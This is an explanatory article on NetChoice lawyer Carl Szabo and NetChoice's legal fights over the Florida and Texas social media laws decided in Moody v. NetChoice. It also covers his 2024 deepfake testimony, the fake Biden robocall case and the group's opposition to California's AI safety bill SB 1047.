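# Carl Szabo and NetChoice's Legal Fight against State Technology and AI Laws

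## Szabo, NetChoice and the lawsuits that reached the Supreme Court

Carl Szabo is an American internet lawyer who spent nearly 14 years at NetChoice, a Washington trade association of online businesses that lobbies on technology law and challenges it in court. He was its vice president and general counsel until 20 September 2024. NetChoice is best known for suing states under the First Amendment, which bars government from abridging the freedom of speech. In 2024 it also worked on artificial intelligence. Szabo testified to Congress on deepfakes (synthetic or altered media that falsely appear to record a real person), and the group campaigned against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Since he left, NetChoice has applied its free-speech argument to state AI bills. That argument comes from a fight over social media that led to the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024).

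Szabo began his career before law school, on the staff of Federal Trade Commissioner Orson Swindle. He later did anti-piracy work for film and video game trade associations and advised law-firm clients on privacy and e-commerce. He also teaches internet law as an adjunct professor at George Mason University's Antonin Scalia Law School. When NetChoice announced his departure, its president, Steve DelBianco, credited him with helping the group grow from a two-man team. NetChoice mentioned "a new opportunity" but did not name a new employer. Its staff biography, *Carl Szabo*, now puts "former" before his title, but the Federalist Society's *Carl M. Szabo* and Fox News' *Carl Szabo* still list him under the old title.

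### The organization and its lawyers

NetChoice was founded in 2001 and has the tax status of a business league. It took in about $22.6 million in 2024 and spent about $21.5 million. Its members in January 2026 included Amazon, Meta, Netflix, Snap, X, eBay, Etsy, Airbnb, PayPal, JPMorgan Chase, OpenAI and the self-driving car company Waymo. TikTok joined in 2019 and left in May 2024 amid reports that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise's office had pressed NetChoice to drop it. The Intercept reported in April 2024 that NetChoice had given more than $800,000 to organizations that later filed briefs supporting it, including $450,000 to the think tank TechFreedom in 2022.

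Szabo's visible role was political. According to the Federalist Society, he testified before Congress and more than three dozen state legislatures. The appearances NetChoice lists include a Senate hearing on Google's advertising business, a House hearing on the market power of platforms, and testimony against bills in Utah and Florida. He held a lobbying license in Wisconsin from August 2023 to October 2024, but his entry in the Wisconsin Ethics Commission's register, *Carl Szabo*, shows no lobbying hours. He also commented regularly in the press. Days before the Supreme Court ruled in NetChoice's own cases, NetChoice quoted his response to another decision, *Murthy v. Missouri*, in which he stressed the importance of protecting online services' "First Amendment right to editorial judgment".

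Paul Clement, a former US solicitor general, argued for NetChoice at the Supreme Court as outside counsel, and four more outside lawyers signed its briefs with him. As general counsel, Szabo presumably had a say in the decision to sue, and DelBianco praised his work "from state capitols to the U.S. Supreme Court", but the Court does not list him among the counsel. The Florida and Texas suits began in 2021, two years before Christopher Marchese founded the NetChoice Litigation Center, the in-house unit that now runs the group's court work. Marchese had joined NetChoice in 2019. NetChoice has since said the center had 25 active cases and promoted Marchese to vice president of litigation and legal strategy.

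### What a challenger has to prove

The First Amendment restrains governments, not companies, so a website does not violate it by deleting a post. But a state may well violate it by ordering the website to restore the post. Such orders raise the problem of compelled speech, which is speech the government forces a person or company to make. Courts are more lenient when a state merely requires a business to disclose plain facts. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 precedent, such a rule can stand if it is reasonably related to preventing consumer deception and does not unduly burden speech.

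For most other restrictions on speech, judges choose between two tests. Under strict scrutiny, a law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and few laws survive. Intermediate scrutiny is milder and requires a law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, without burdening much more speech than needed.

A company that challenges a law may have to obey it for years if it waits for a full trial. Challengers therefore usually ask at once for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks enforcement while the case is pending. To grant one, the judge has to find, among other things, that the challenger will probably win. So most of the rulings discussed here are predictions about who will win, based on limited evidence.

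The challenger must also decide how much of the law to attack. An as-applied challenge asks the court to stop a law from being used against particular parties or conduct, and the state can still enforce it against everyone else. A facial challenge asks the court to strike down the whole law. The American Enterprise Institute commentary *The Supreme Court’s Rebuke of Government Manipulation of the Marketplace of Ideas* describes it as an attack on the statute's text, apart from any specific plaintiff or set of facts. Facial challenges appeal to trade associations because one suit can free all their members before the law takes effect.

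A facial challenge carries a heavier burden of proof. Outside free-speech law, the challenger ordinarily has to show that the statute has no valid applications. The Supreme Court requires less in First Amendment cases: a substantial number of the law's applications must be unconstitutional, judged against its plainly legitimate ones. Justice Samuel Alito described this as a fraction, with the unconstitutional applications on top and all possible applications underneath. The challenger has to establish both numbers.

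### Florida, Texas and a split between appeals courts

Both laws date from 2021 and responded to complaints that large platforms silenced conservatives. Florida's SB 7072, the bill Szabo testified against, covers platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or more than 100 million monthly users. It forbids them to remove, label or demote a "journalistic enterprise" because of what it publishes, or to demote posts by or about political candidates. It also requires platforms to apply their rules consistently and to send users a "thorough rationale" within seven days of taking down or altering a post. Legislators originally exempted any company that owned a theme park in the state, then repealed the exemption after Governor Ron DeSantis fell out with Disney.

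Under Texas's HB 20, social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly users may not "censor" users or their posts based on viewpoint. Censoring includes blocking, removing, demonetizing and "de-boosting". At oral argument, the state's solicitor general said a platform could remove every post about Al-Qaeda, but could not remove the favorable ones without also removing the hostile ones. When a platform removes a user's content, it must also give the user a reason and allow an appeal, which it must address within 14 days.

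NetChoice and a second trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), brought facial challenges to both laws. They won preliminary injunctions from federal judges in Florida in June 2021 and in Texas that December. Both judges thought the laws probably infringed the platforms' editorial judgment.

The two federal appeals courts disagreed. In May 2022 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, upheld nearly all of the injunction. It reasoned that a platform expresses a view about what is worth reading when it removes or demotes a post, and that a duty to explain millions of such decisions a day would chill that expression. It let Florida enforce only the provisions that make platforms publish their general policies. In the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, a panel first let HB 20 take effect in a one-sentence order, but the Supreme Court blocked the law again within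 weeks by a vote of five to four. In September 2022 the same panel ruled for Texas in full, two to one. It held that content moderation is "not speech", and that even if it were, the state could regulate it to protect a diversity of ideas. It also reasoned that the platforms could provide the required explanations by scaling up a complaint process they already ran. The Supreme Court took both cases to resolve the conflict.

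### Curation as speech

In her majority opinion of 1 July 2024, Justice Elena Kagan sided firmly with the platforms on whether content moderation is expression. The Supreme Court had already ruled that the government could not force a newspaper to print a candidate's reply (*Tornillo*, 1974), a utility to enclose a consumer group's material with its bills (*PG&E*, 1986), or the organizers of a St. Patrick's Day parade to admit a gay pride contingent (*Hurley*, 1995). Kagan drew from these cases the rule that selecting and arranging other people's speech is itself expression, so an order to include what the compiler wants to leave out interferes with the compiler's own message.

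The rule protects only a party whose own expression the order would change, and this limit matters for every later case. A shopping mall had to allow leafleters, and law schools had to host military recruiters, because neither was expressing anything by providing the space.

Kagan put Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage in the same category as the newspaper. Both companies publish long rules on what they disfavor and write algorithms to carry them out. Texas had argued that platforms that accept nearly everything cannot be editors. Kagan answered that the parade organizers had also let in almost everyone, and that the platforms exclude a great deal. In one quarter of 2021, Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech from its feed. Under HB 20, Facebook could no longer disfavor a post for supporting Nazi ideology or encouraging teenage suicide, since those are viewpoints.

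Kagan thought Texas's justification for HB 20 would fail even intermediate scrutiny, the milder test, so she did not decide whether strict scrutiny applied. Texas wanted to correct the balance of opinion on the platforms, and a state may not alter private speech for that purpose. She added that many other interests could justify regulating social media, and that the ruling did not put NetChoice's members beyond regulation on "a whole array of subjects".

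### Why both judgments fell anyway

All nine justices agreed to vacate both appeals court judgments and send the cases back, because neither court had done the analysis that a facial challenge requires. Both sides had argued as if the laws concerned only the main feeds of the largest platforms. But the laws might also cover direct messages, Gmail's spam filter, customer reviews on Etsy, Uber, or payments between friends on Venmo. Carrying a private message probably involves much less editorial choice than arranging a feed, and a state might be free to regulate it. The lower courts would have to work out everything the laws cover, decide which applications are unconstitutional, and weigh those against the constitutional ones. They would have to do the same for the requirement that platforms explain removals.

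Kagan called this burden "the price" of NetChoice's decision to challenge the laws as a whole. Alito was harsher, blaming NetChoice for the thin record. He said it had been reluctant to disclose which of its members the laws covered, had objected when Florida asked for time to gather evidence, and had never shown how its members' algorithms work. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined Kagan's opinion in full, advised the companies to bring as-applied challenges over particular functions instead.

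NetChoice called the result a win, and Marchese, speaking for the group, said that the Court "agreed with all our First Amendment arguments". In the same statement, NetChoice acknowledged that the cases were going back for more fact-finding and correctly noted that the trial judges' injunctions would stay in force, which was what mattered in practice to its member companies. But "all" is too strong. NetChoice had asked the Court to hold both laws invalid on their face, and no justice agreed that it had shown they were. It had also challenged the duty to explain removals, and the Court left that question open. The Court vacated the Eleventh Circuit judgment in NetChoice's favor along with the Fifth Circuit judgment against it. The favorable passages on the two feeds had only five votes. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the survey of precedents but declined to apply them on so little evidence,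 and Alito, with Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, dismissed the discussion of the feeds as unnecessary to the outcome.

NetChoice's opponents overstated the ruling in the other direction. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Supreme Court Deals Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign to Immunize Itself* (2024) called the decision "a huge loss for NetChoice" and read it as excluding content-neutral design choices from protection, a question the majority did not decide. In the American Economic Liberties Project's *Supreme Court Sends NetChoice Decision Back to Lower Courts* (2024), the law professor Zephyr Teachout said that NetChoice had "very clearly lost". Florida's attorney general, Ashley Moody, also claimed a win. In Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Supreme Court’s NetChoice Cases*, she said she was pleased that the justices had rejected the lower court's "flawed reasoning",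 though Kagan wrote that the Eleventh Circuit saw the First Amendment issues much as the majority did. The Eleventh Circuit's error was skipping the facial analysis.

CCIA, which had as much at stake as NetChoice, gave a fairer account. It said that the cases must go back to the lower courts, but that the Court also held that the First Amendment protects editorial decisions online. The law professor Eric Goldman (2024), in *Speech Nirvanas on the Internet*, likewise found the remand "anti-climactic" and Kagan's opinion a celebration of online speech. That seems about right. NetChoice gained reasoning it could quote in later cases but won no final judgment against either law.

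### The algorithms the Court set aside

Whether that reasoning protects a platform depends on how it sorts its content. Kagan tied protection to the written standards that Facebook and YouTube enforce. In a footnote, she did not address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", showing people what they seem to want without applying any independent standard. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, noted that the ruling also leaves unclear which other services have a right to curate. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* notes that states with a valid interest may regulate even curation that follows written guidelines.

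In her concurrence, Barrett took the footnote further by considering cases with progressively less human involvement in the decision. If people at a company decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find and delete them, she wrote, the First Amendment protects that even if no person looks at the individual posts, because the algorithm only carries out their choice. An algorithm that shows each user more of what the user already clicked on might be different. She then described a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content, with a large language model determining what counts as hateful. She asked, without answering, whether any human being with First Amendment rights had chosen to reject a particular view. She worried that technology may "attenuate the connection" between the removal of a post and a person's right to decide which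 ideas deserve expression.

Alito, writing also for Thomas and Gorsuch, similarly asked whether moderation decisions made by AI are as expressive as human ones, since platforms increasingly use AI systems whose own programmers cannot fully explain the results. In all, four justices questioned how far First Amendment protection extends to moderation by AI, and one of them, Barrett, supplied the fifth vote for the passages on Facebook and YouTube. NetChoice therefore cannot safely rely on *Moody* to defend a platform that lets an AI model judge what to moderate.

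State trial courts have since taken up the question in Kagan's footnote. One of them is hearing Illinois's suit over TikTok's recommendations, which JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, has discussed. The AI question is further from an answer, and Barrett and Alito raised it only about software that sorts what people have written, not software that generates text.

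## Szabo's 2024 testimony that existing law already covers AI

On 12 March 2024, while the Florida and Texas cases were still before the Supreme Court, Szabo testified on deepfakes to a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee. His written statement for NetChoice, *Testimony of Carl Szabo* (2024), covers much more than deepfakes and is his fullest account of how government should treat AI. The First Amendment, NetChoice's main argument in court, is secondary here. Szabo mainly argued that AI is "already heavily regulated", so Congress should make sure agencies enforce existing laws and add new ones only to fill gaps.

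### From existing laws to small gaps

Szabo's premise was that a business must follow the same rules whether or not it uses AI. A hospital's AI system must comply with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and a lender's must comply with credit reporting and equal credit opportunity laws. Other laws apply in every sector. The FTC Act bars unfair and deceptive practices, civil rights and housing statutes bar discrimination, and the victim of a damaging deepfake can sue for defamation.

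Szabo inferred that the "vast majority" of malicious deepfakes are already illegal, since laws against harassment, fraud and identity theft apply regardless of the tool used. He therefore argued that new AI laws would slow innovation while adding little protection. But he named two gaps in existing law, nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of adults and AI-altered images of child abuse. When Representative William Timmons asked whether such gaps needed attention, Szabo answered "Hundred percent," according to the hearing transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Addressing Real Harm Done by Deepfakes* (2024).

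The premise is sound, but a law can apply to a harm and still do little about it. Ari Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, who testified alongside Szabo, recalled that existing tort law had failed many victims who agreed to have a real intimate picture taken but not to its distribution, and that legislatures had to write new statutes. Szabo cited a report that police investigate only 1 percent of reported child sexual abuse material. He took this as a reason to give police more resources, but it is also a reason to doubt that legal coverage protects people by itself.

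Timmons found another weak point when he asked what law would apply to a fake video of President Biden falling out of his helicopter. Szabo replied, "It depends," mentioned satire and the special rules for public figures, and then suggested defamation or misappropriation. Timmons doubted that showing a man falling over was defamatory, especially if he had fallen on other occasions. Szabo had no clear answer. His argument works better for deepfakes used to commit a familiar wrong, such as fraud, than for those that merely make someone look bad.

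### The two model bills

Szabo appended two draft bills to fill the gaps he had named. Both define a deepfake as visual media that a reasonable observer would mistake for an authentic record of a person's speech, conduct or likeness.

The Stop Deepfake CSAM (child sexual abuse material) Act would make it a crime to knowingly possess or distribute a sexual deepfake of a minor. The offender must know that it is a deepfake and that it depicts a minor, but need not intend any harm. The bill covers only deepfakes of real minors, not images of wholly invented children. At the hearing, Szabo explained the constitutional reason for this limit. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban that covered images with no actual victim.

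But he overstated the gap in federal law. He told the subcommittee that a prosecution required "an actual photo" and that offenders could therefore escape by altering innocent pictures of children. Since 1996, the federal definition of child pornography has included images modified so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct, and *Ashcroft* did not strike down that clause. The draft reads more like a bill for state legislatures with a federal citation added, and even leaves the meaning of "possess" to "state law". Szabo said that Wisconsin was about to enact versions of both bills.

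His second draft, the Stop Non-Consensual Distribution of Intimate Deepfake Media Act, would let victims sue for the greater of actual damages or statutory damages, which he suggested capping at $10,000. A victim would have to prove that the distributor knew, or had reason to know, that the person depicted had not consented, and that the distributor acted with "intent to coerce, harass, or intimidate". The intent requirement is demanding because someone who posted a deepfake for money or to amuse friends could deny having that intent. Waldman objected to relying on civil suits alone because they are expensive and many perpetrators could not pay a judgment.

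The second bill exempts constitutionally protected speech, including satire, parody and commentary, and has a safe harbor for media that clearly discloses that the events shown are not real. The child abuse bill has neither safeguard, though Szabo wrote that both bills did. The safe harbor is also hard to defend for pornography, because a label keeps viewers from being deceived but leaves the victim's face in the video.

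Both drafts also protect online services from liability for information that someone else provided, as Section 230, a 1996 federal law, already does for websites. The drafts do not settle whether a company whose own AI system generates the image could claim that protection.

Congress has since gone further than Szabo proposed with the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, whether real or AI-made, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. For a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors need not prove that the publisher intended harm if the publication caused it. The act also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This duty, which Szabo's drafts did not include, has applied since May 2026.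 Congress also did roughly what he asked on a smaller point. He had told the subcommittee that reported child abuse material was being deleted too soon, and in May 2024 the REPORT Act extended the time that online services must preserve it from 90 days to a year.

### Labels in Iowa, likenesses in Tennessee

Szabo's main drafting complaint was that legislators define AI too broadly. At the hearing, he said that some state definitions would cover "a calculator or a refrigerator". In his written testimony, he cited Iowa's House File 2549, a bill on election advertising that the state House had passed six days earlier.

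The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2549* (2024) defines AI as any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" affecting a real or virtual environment to serve goals set by people. Published material would need a label saying it was generated using AI if it was "generated through the use of" such a system and designed to expressly advocate for or against a candidate or ballot issue. Omitting the label could bring up to 90 days in jail and a fine of up to $1,000. The original version made the omission a felony.

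Szabo argued that the bill's definition could cover automatic cropping and color correction, so that a truthful advertisement would have to carry a label calling it fake. Voters would then learn nothing from the labels, and campaigns might avoid ordinary editing tools for fear of prosecution. The definition is broad enough to include a program that decides where to crop a photo. But cropping a photo may not amount to generating it, and a court could read the bill more narrowly than Szabo did.

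Szabo did not discuss the next subsection, which was a better example. It would require a different label, announcing a "materially deceptive depiction of a candidate", on any image altered to change the candidate's "saturation, brightness, contrast, color, or other visible quality". Anyone who brightened a dark photograph of a candidate would have to label it deceptive, whether or not they used AI. The problem was how the subsection described the forbidden conduct, so a narrower definition of AI would not have fixed it.

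Szabo also did not discuss the part of the bill closest to his own approach, a ban on deceptive deepfakes of candidates within 90 days of an election unless they carry a disclosure. The ban would apply only where there was intent to injure a reputation or deceive a voter, and it would exempt satire and online platforms.

The 2024 bill appears to have stalled after the House vote, and Iowa legislators later proposed the same label and definition again. In 2026, after Szabo had left NetChoice, the Iowa House passed a bill much closer to what he had wanted. The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2609* concerns "realistic but false" media, and the version the House passed on 12 March does not hold technology companies responsible for material they merely host for others. LegiList's bill-tracking page *HF 2609* (2026) lists the bill's last action as referral to a subcommittee five days later.

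Szabo cited Tennessee as an example of a legislature that corrected itself. The state's ELVIS Act protects people's names, voices and likenesses against imitation. Szabo said the original bill exposed people to lawsuits for almost any unauthorized use, including posting a photograph of a celebrity at a concert. A speaker who relied on the First Amendment would still have had to defend the claim in court. He said legislators then added a demanding requirement about the defendant's state of mind and limited the bill to people who exploit a likeness for commercial gain. Governor Bill Lee signed the bill nine days after the hearing. The enacted version also allows suits against suppliers of tools whose primary purpose is to produce a person's likeness or voice without permission. That provision probably doesn't cover general-purpose image generators.

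### The fake Biden robocall

Szabo's principal evidence that existing law works was a call to New Hampshire voters that faked President Biden's voice. He dated the call to January 2023, a year too early, and incorrectly wrote that the voice announced Biden's withdrawal from the race for health reasons. The Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which penalized the man responsible, reproduces the message. The voice told Democrats to skip the primary and "save your vote for the November election", and did not mention withdrawing.

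The second error affects his legal argument, because he cited a New Hampshire ban on falsely announcing a candidate's withdrawal, which would not have covered this call. The words he quoted also do not appear in the section he cited, as published in the New Hampshire General Court's *Chapter 664 Political Expenditures and Contributions*. That section requires recorded political messages to identify who is behind them and who is paying for them.

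Szabo also told the subcommittee that the voice-authentication company Pindrop had traced the audio to ElevenLabs, an AI speech company, and that police had obtained the culprit's name from ElevenLabs and arrested him. Pindrop did identify the software, but according to the FCC, investigators found the culprit by tracing the calls back through the phone companies. They led to Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had hired a New Orleans magician to make the recording for $150. Prosecutors did not charge Kramer until May, and Fortune (2024) gave his first court date as 5 June. Szabo said ElevenLabs had probably limited the calls' reach by suspending the account, but by the FCC's count, all 9,581 calls had gone out by 7:12 p.m. on 21 January, before anyone had traced the audio.

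Szabo could have cited an FCC ruling from the month before he testified as a good example of an old statute applying to a new technology without new action by Congress. On 8 February 2024, the commission confirmed that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" apply to AI-generated voices.

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a different statute, the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009. His offense was displaying someone else's phone number to defraud voters and cause harm. The number was associated with the treasurer of a group urging voters to write in Biden's name. The fine did not depend on the fake voice, and Inside Global Tech (2024) noted that the FCC had not accused Kramer of violating the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the robocall law on Szabo's list. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to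 pay $1 million.

In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 charges, half for felony voter suppression and half for impersonating a candidate. Ramer (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, that Kramer admitted arranging the calls and testified that he had meant them as a warning about unregulated AI. He argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was only a straw poll that the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned. His lawyers added that Biden was not a declared candidate and that the message never gave Biden's name.

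A civil suit by the League of Women Voters and three voters succeeded. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) found Kramer liable under the Voting Rights Act, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two state election laws, including the one Szabo had misquoted. The magistrate judge explained that Kramer's acquittal did not bar the civil claims because they rested on different statutes and required less proof. In November 2025 the district judge approved $7,500 for each voter and a nationwide injunction, which the League called a landmark. But Kramer had never appeared in court, so the judges took the plaintiffs' allegations as true. They also assumed, without deciding, that private parties may sue under this part of the Voting Rights Act. The judgment is therefore a weak precedent for future cases, which defendants may contest.

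Insurance Journal (2025) reported in December that Kramer was refusing to pay either the voters or the FCC. If he keeps refusing, the Justice Department can try to collect the fine, as CyberScoop noted.

Szabo was right that authorities could act against the call without a new AI law. The acquittal does not disprove this, because the reported defense was about the status of the primary and of Biden's candidacy. A deepfake law limited to declared candidates might have met the same objection. But Szabo was wrong to present the episode as proof that existing law was working well. Nobody went to prison, and almost two years after the calls Kramer had yet to pay the fine or the damages. The penalties came from neither wire fraud law nor the FTC Act, both of which Szabo had listed.

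### Congress, the president and the companies

Szabo argued that any new federal AI law must come from Congress. He called President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI unconstitutional under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before the executive branch decides matters of great economic or political importance. He also warned that the order would entrench "a few large tech giants", although NetChoice's own members included Amazon and Meta.

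The constitutional argument was weak. Much of the order directed federal agencies, which presidents ordinarily have the power to do. Its main requirement for private companies, that developers of the most powerful models report on their training and safety tests, relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. It is debatable whether the act authorizes this requirement, but Szabo did not discuss that question. No court settled it before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. NetChoice has since used an AI order issued by Trump.

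Szabo proposed three principles for companies. Transparency meant disclosing when and why they use AI and, where it materially affects consumers, perhaps explaining the main factors behind its decisions. Accountability meant applying existing liability rules to AI as to any other tool. Security meant protecting the personal data used in training. He wanted government to promote these principles through "guidelines and incentives", so the disclosure he favored was largely voluntary. NetChoice has since opposed making it mandatory. The only broad statute he requested was a federal privacy law that would preempt state privacy laws.

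Szabo also discussed the companies' responsibilities in signed answers to Representative Nick Langworthy, published as *NetChoice Response to QFR House Oversight* (2024). Langworthy had asked whether he knew of any generative AI models with guardrails against producing child abuse material. "All of them," Szabo wrote, pointing to precautions at companies such as Amazon, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. He cited *Sony v. Universal* (1984) on liability, a case in which the Supreme Court declined to hold the maker of a video recorder responsible for its customers' copyright infringement. He compared online platforms to telephones and paper, whose makers are not held responsible for the crimes people plan with them.

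The comparison fits a service that carries users' words better than one that produces images on request. Langworthy had asked about content "generated on their systems", and Szabo answered mostly about what users post. "All of them" also contradicted testimony Szabo had heard five weeks earlier. John Shehan of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports of online child abuse, had testified at the same hearing that generative AI platforms other than OpenAI were generally making no meaningful effort to detect, report or prevent it. According to the House Oversight Committee transcript, he added that Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, had not even registered to send reports.

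## The campaign against California's SB 1047

Five months after Szabo told Congress that existing law already covers most AI harms, NetChoice was trying to stop SB 1047, a California bill based on the opposite view. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had introduced it in February 2024 to prevent catastrophes involving frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024), the Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, the Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate then approved the amendments 30 to 9. Opponents were left hoping that Governor Gavin Newsom would veto it.

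### What the final bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) became the developer of a new covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill mostly concerned models that did not exist yet, since no publicly released model had reached 10^26 operations in July 2024, according to Wiener's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), a letter to two startup investors opposed to the bill.

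SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

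Before training a model, a developer would have to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol setting out how the developer would test for dangerous capabilities and when it would order a shutdown. The developer would also have to publish a redacted copy of the protocol. Before release, it would have to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year.

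"Reasonable care," the ordinary standard in negligence law, does not require a developer to guarantee that no harm will occur. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies. The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. These penalties would have applied only to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

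Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a think tank commentary mostly critical of the bill's opponents, went further and said that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent. But the bill put no such condition on injunctions, and harm well short of "critical" could trigger a penalty.

### The letter and the article

NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups asked Newsom in a joint letter to veto the bill. The copy in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) is dated 27 August, a day before the Assembly vote. The other signers were R Street, the Bay Area Council, Chamber of Progress, Context Fund, Engine, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechFreedom, which NetChoice had helped fund. The eight groups described themselves as coming "from across the ideological spectrum".

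NetChoice also published its own article, *Flicking the Kill Switch on California's AI Leadership*, apparently shortly before the letter. It closely follows Szabo's congressional testimony and repeats his robocall example and the two gaps he wanted new laws to fill.

But neither text is Szabo's. Only organizations signed the letter, and he appears to have made no public statement about SB 1047. He was still general counsel when the letter went out, so he may well have influenced it.

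Neither text makes a First Amendment argument, although NetChoice had won the favorable passages of *Moody* only weeks earlier. A free-speech claim would have been weak against most of the bill, which regulated conduct such as testing and security. It would have been more plausible against the duty to publish a safety protocol, since NetChoice had challenged disclosure rules in Florida and Texas as compelled speech.

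### Development or misuse

The signatories' main objection was that SB 1047 "regulates model development instead of misuse". They wanted the law to hold bad actors directly responsible, and said that the legislature was already advancing bills to do so, but did not name any. The AI bills listed that month in Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) dealt with matters such as deepfakes, election advertising and discrimination, not weapons or attacks on power grids.

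The signatories described the bill correctly, but whether its approach was a flaw depends on the kind of harm. Fraud and sexual deepfakes usually involve an offender to punish and a victim who can sue, but after an engineered epidemic, punishment would come far too late, and the culprit may be dead or abroad. If a model causes damage while acting largely on its own, there may be no one who misused it.

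Existing law does not hold only misusers responsible. Wiener pointed out that people harmed by a model can already sue its developer under tort law, whatever the developer's size, and Brookings concluded that SB 1047 largely clarified what reasonable care meant for frontier developers. This weakens the claim that the bill would create a strange new form of liability. The best argument that California still needed the bill is that tort suits follow an injury, while SB 1047 required tests, plans and audits beforehand. Those were real new burdens, and Wiener understated them with the phrase "light touch."

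To argue that the standard of care was impossible to meet, the signatories quoted eight California members of Congress, who had written on 15 August that developers could hardly "certify certain outcomes". The quotation was already out of date because legislators had since amended the bill substantially, as the same House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged on 19 August, though they still saw serious problems with it. The amendments replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of reasonable care, and even the earlier duty expressly did not require certainty.

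In its *Request for Veto* (2024), a separate letter that NetChoice did not sign, the California Chamber of Commerce made the objection more concrete. The Chamber argued that if someone fine-tuned a model on weapons data that its original developer had never used, the developer would be liable for the result. It compared this to holding an engine's designer liable for every dangerous vehicle built around the engine. Under the bill, however, liability depended on whether the developer had taken reasonable care, and harms that the developer's own work had not caused or materially enabled were excluded.

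The objection is stronger for open models, which anyone can download and modify. Brookings noted that people had stripped the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer that knew this and still released a model with dangerous capabilities might have failed the test of reasonable care, so NetChoice had reason to warn that the bill could discourage some open releases. Whether discouraging a release is a drawback or the purpose of the bill depends on how dangerous the model is.

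### The kill switch

NetChoice's article was much less accurate about the shutdown requirement. It warned that nobody would develop open-source AI because "competitors could shut down their work", and that regulators could disable a model on a whim. The bill did not let competitors or regulators shut down models themselves. It required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Wiener had said in both his letters that this was the intent. Earlier drafts were ambiguous on this point, as Brookings conceded, but the final amendments made it clear.

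The provision closest to NetChoice's fear required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off the computing resources a customer was using to train or run models. Some cloud companies compete with their customers in AI, but the bill gave them no new right to use this capability against a rival.

NetChoice also warned that the bill's definition of artificial intelligence could cover photo editing and text-to-speech tools. Szabo had made a similar complaint about state bills in March, and it had some merit for Iowa's bill. The definition hardly mattered in SB 1047, because the duties on developers applied only to models above the computing and cost thresholds.

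### "Entirely theoretical" harms

The signatories called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used an AI model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but the bill was meant to prevent the first such attack, so the better question was whether models were becoming capable of helping with one. They cited only one piece of research on that question, and quoted its conclusion that large language models "pose no existential threat to humanity".

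The sentence comes from a 2024 University of Bath press release, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity*. Researchers at Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt had studied "emergent abilities", meaning a model's success at tasks nobody had explicitly trained it to do. Some earlier work had taken these abilities as a sign that larger models might unexpectedly learn to reason and plan. The team ran thousands of experiments and attributed the abilities instead to a combination of memory, skill with language and the capacity to follow instructions and copy the pattern of a few examples in the prompt.

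This bears on whether a model might develop dangerous abilities that nobody foresaw, but has little bearing on whether a person could use a model to build a weapon, the first harm on the bill's list. An attacker would need a model with extensive knowledge and the ability to follow instructions, and the researchers credited models with both. The release said that people could still misuse the technology. Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, cautioned that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all".

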